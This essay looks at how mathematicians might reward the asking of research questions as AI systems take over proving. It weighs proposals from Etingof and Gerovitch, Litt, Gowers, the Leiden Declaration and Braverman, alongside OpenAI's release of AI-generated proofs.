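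Whether this works depends on where questions come from. Tao said in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that new problems arise from the slow, careful search for a solution, and that people may get worse at discovering them if AI cuts that search too short (안, 2026, *AI가 수학 난제 척척 풀자…천재 수학자가 걱정하는 이유*). A survey respondent who likes working with AI noticed a small case of this. They find it hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after a model has given them five, and they had missed some obvious observations because the model hadn't suggested them.

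Huh's career supports Tao, since his best questions came out of proofs that he and his colleagues had struggled to find. But the work on matrix multiplication is evidence against Tao's view, because Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam asked how far OpenAI's argument could go although they had not found it themselves. People can evidently get a new question from a proof that they have only read. All three, however, learned mathematics before a machine could do their research for them, and the first students to learn it since then are only now starting.

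## How could mathematics reward questions as well as answers?

Mathematicians have occasionally rewarded a question. In 2014 the International Mathematical Union gave Subhash Khot the Nevanlinna Prize, its award for the mathematics of computing, largely for formulating the unique games problem, which was still unsolved, and showing how much depended on it. But the prize came twelve years after he published the conjecture, and a postdoc usually has to find the next job within two or three. To help young mathematicians, somebody has to judge questions long before their value is clear.

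Other mathematicians would mostly have to judge the questions. Universities pay the salaries but largely defer to each field's opinion of who does good work, according to *Math after AI* (2026). The kind of work that earns a reputation has also changed over time. People remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi less for their discoveries than for organizing known results. Mathematicians could therefore change much of what they reward without permission from governments or AI companies.

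### Hiring by conversation

Etingof and Gerovitch, who expect people to go on choosing the questions for now, want mathematicians to give up what they call the "ownership culture". In this culture, the first person to prove a theorem gets lasting credit, and a list of such credits leads to jobs and prizes. This can discourage people from explaining results. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He had already left academia to found a company, and he never wrote the theorem down. Anyone else who wrote out a proof would have been working on a theorem Bessis had already claimed.

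Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to look for understanding, judgment, independent vision and the ability to communicate, rather than rely on publication lists. Committees would learn about these qualities from talks, interviews, long conversations and letters by people who know the candidate well. A theorem proved with a lot of help from AI would count as much as any other, because the committee would be assessing the person.

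Suppose a candidate gives a talk on Huh's first proof of the colouring conjecture, and someone asks what goes wrong for the non-Pappus matroid. A candidate who understands the proof will explain that the argument removes lines from a space, and that this matroid has no such lines. A very good candidate might ask how much of the argument works without a space, the question that led to the 2015 proof. A committee can learn from a conversation like this whether somebody asks good questions, which it can rarely learn from a publication list. It would need less famous material, though, since anyone can look up this example.

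It also partly answers a respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, who asked how a hiring committee will know that they are smart if AI can replicate their papers. But it takes a lot of time. If three committee members each spend an hour with each of 300 applicants, they need 900 hours in total. Talking to only 15 applicants takes 45 hours, but the committee then needs a quick way to choose those 15 and will be tempted to count papers. Conversation also favours confident speakers and people who already know someone on the committee.

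*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) similarly predicts that committees will hire people who contribute to human understanding and communicate well, including about mathematics created by AI. Anyone can check this after a few hiring seasons by looking at who got the jobs.

Etingof and Gerovitch would also no longer require a doctoral thesis to contain the first proof of anything. Its originality could lie in a question, a method or a connection. This proposal would reward asking questions more directly than the others here, and a single department could try it. But examiners would have to judge a question's worth within months. Read's question about colouring polynomials might have failed, because its worth took so long to become clear. Examiners might also prefer fashionable questions, and students would soon learn which ones pass. An oral examination would help somewhat, because examiners could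 ask students why they chose their question and what they had tried.

Their third idea is a small research group that uses AI together. Students with a shared background meet with a professor, discuss a topic and take notes. The professor gives the notes to an AI system and asks for a response. The students divide up the response, check it and discuss it. The group then writes up the ideas in a document that it keeps revising. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge the group by how much its members develop as well as by the mathematics they produce.

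Because the students talk before the AI system sees anything, their notes also record which questions they thought of themselves. Committees that reward questions may need such records, since they could otherwise easily reward some that came from ChatGPT. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including mathematics. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the model what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and the results are not specific to mathematicians.

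### Litt's case against rewarding the skills AI lacks

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks it would be unwise to reward people for asking questions just because AI is worse at it. In his September essay *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he agrees that AI systems are arguably still worse than people at asking questions, building theories and explaining. But models improve much faster than universities adapt. If a department changed its thesis rules in 2027, the new rules would apply to students who finish around 2032. Litt would rather plan for AI that surpasses people at most or all of mathematics, and adjust later if it stays weak at something.

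A month earlier, he had given a talk on what could go wrong, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), at a summit hosted by OpenAI. In it he tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but progress stalls, and he stresses that the story is not a prediction. It starts with things that were already happening. Three groups had found very similar proofs of the same conjecture in probability almost simultaneously, and at least two of them had used AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reproducing each other's results.

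In the story, universities keep rewarding papers, so the best career strategy is to play "the slot machine for conjectures", which means asking a model several times a day to choose a conjecture, settle it and check the work. The mathematician learns nothing, and hardly anyone reads the result. People also stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a whole paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues had already told Litt that they no longer discussed their unfinished work.

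By 2029 in Litt's story, models also pose conjectures and build theories. People still help to choose the questions by directing computing power towards those they find interesting, but few of them engage with the answers. If the story is plausible, letting people pick the questions is not enough to prevent the loss of insight that Huh fears.

Litt also shows that people are asking fewer questions on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians post questions from their research. The number had been falling slowly for years as people moved to chat services such as Discord, but he attributes much of the drop since the start of 2025 to AI. The number of answers fell too. MathOverflow already gives points to people whose questions other users like, so points alone have not been enough to keep people asking in public.

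Counting questions would work even worse for hiring. Litt jokes that a computer could conjecture every mathematical statement in alphabetical order, and a department that counted conjectures would have to reward that. Counting only the questions that other people take up would be harder to cheat, but friends could take up each other's questions or have their AI agents do it. Rewarding good questions therefore requires somebody to read and judge them, even though opinions differ.

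Huh aims to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to train high-quality mathematicians. He wants to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door. He expects an explosion of new mathematics, which would create more need than ever for people who understand it. The institutional changes he wants make sense even if AI doesn't surpass people, as long as producing mathematical text is becoming disconnected from understanding it. That is hard to dispute after Alpöge's unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

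Litt's objection is strong against rewarding questions as a product that only people can supply, but weaker against asking students to pose questions as practice. Etingof and Gerovitch already treat problem-solving as practice, since they expect it to decline as professional output but remain essential for training.

### Rules for authors, journals and funders

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a conference in September 2025. A working group of 16, including Bryna Kra, published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group warns that research questions may get priority because they suit automation, when experts should choose them for their deeper significance. This is close to Huh's warning, but the group worried about which questions people choose, while Huh worried that people would value only the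 answers.

The group asks authors to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness, and try to find and credit the earlier work behind a result. It asks professional societies and funders to insist on peer review and support public laboratories independent of industry, and suggests that they might require a human description of the main arguments in an AI-generated proof. It also wants governments to pay for public computing.

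Most of these requests would make answers slower to appear and more trustworthy, but wouldn't reward anyone for asking a question. The public laboratories could do more, because their researchers could pursue questions that no company would choose for a demonstration, but they would need a lot of money. The other requests are voluntary, and an AI company can ignore journals by publishing on its own website.

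Mathematicians disagreed about the declaration. The European Mathematical Society's executive committee acknowledged a wide range of views, including in its own discussions, in *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Timothy Gowers didn't sign the declaration, and he later declined to sign the medalists' statement. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarizes his reasons for not signing the declaration. He saw no practical way to slow AI development, and he feared a future in which mathematics exists but no community of human experts understands it. He proposed giving more credit to people who explain and integrate machine results than to those who generate them.

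Under Gowers's rule, writing a guide like Rubinstein's to the Riemann proof would count for more than asking a model for another theorem. The rule would reward questions indirectly, since studying a proof can lead to new questions, as it did for Huh. But AI can write explanations too, and it helped with Rubinstein's, so a committee would have to talk to the author to find out how much they understood.

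*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) goes much further, proposing that departments reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. This might protect the habit of working through a problem unaided, but departments have no reliable way to check that a paper is AI-free. Favoring such papers would also give mathematicians a reason to hide their use of AI, which would undermine the disclosure that the Leiden group wants. The paper also makes a less divisive suggestion, that journals certify that people understand a result, though somebody would first have to work out how to test that.

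### What OpenAI offered

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group of mathematicians. When it released its manuscripts on 6 October, it promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result needed roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A group of people could easily spend longer than that understanding one of the proofs.

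The promise of funding did not win over the critics. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association pointed out that the advisory group had begun its advice by saying that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI says it drew on the group's recommendations for how to release the results, but also that it is important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics, so it seems to have taken the advice about publishing but not the advice about testing. Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in the same year as Huh, said he cried after the October release and that OpenAI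 had "annihilated my field of research".

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results, including the one that settles the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to understand the results. These experts also advised the company on how to release the results. On 16 November, it expanded a programme to give 200,000 researchers free access to its best public models, according to OpenAI's *Science*.

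Shepherds and workshops could also lead people from a proof to new questions. But the company decides which problems its models attempt, so its money would draw attention to those problems and away from others. It also can't give a shepherd a permanent job in a mathematics department. Unless hiring committees value this work, a young mathematician who spends a year explaining OpenAI's results may be worse off than one who spends it producing more of them. Free access to models makes answers even easier to get, but doesn't reward anyone for asking questions.

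### If AI learns to ask good questions

A thesis built around an original question would lose much of its value as evidence if a model could supply an equally good question in minutes. Departments would then have the same problem with questions that they now have with theorems. Hiring by conversation would still make sense, because it tests understanding rather than output. Gowers's proposal would also still make sense if somebody checks the explainer's understanding, as would research groups that exist partly to train their members. The Leiden group's rules on disclosure and credit would matter more, since they would have to cover questions as well as proofs.

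People would still have to decide which of the machine's questions to pursue. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that a machine may propose good questions but cannot decide what matters to mathematicians. For a long time, mathematicians could leave most such decisions to a "familiar scoreboard" of hard problems. He thinks they now have to argue openly about what is worth doing, even if outsiders accuse them of unfairly changing their standards. He compares them to appraisers who lower the price of gold after the invention of alchemy, which nobody would blame them for doing.

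This makes subjective judgment of questions part of the job, but leaves open whose judgment should prevail. Braverman mentions mathematicians who care most about understanding, competition, joy, teaching or applications, and leaves it to the community to combine their views. In practice, senior professors sit on most of the committees. Their preferences, such as the low opinion of combinatorics that Gowers complained about, would have more power in a system based on taste than in one based on counting theorems.

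It also assumes that mathematicians will remain in charge of their subject. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues feared that its future "may ultimately not be up to us", and universities might defer less to mathematicians if machines supplied both the questions and the answers. Braverman replies that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, and that society needs people who can control machines instead of deferring to their output. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town must maintain even when nothing is burning. Expertise takes years to develop and constant practice to keep, so by their argument people should keep forming and pursuing questions even if a machine can ask better ones.
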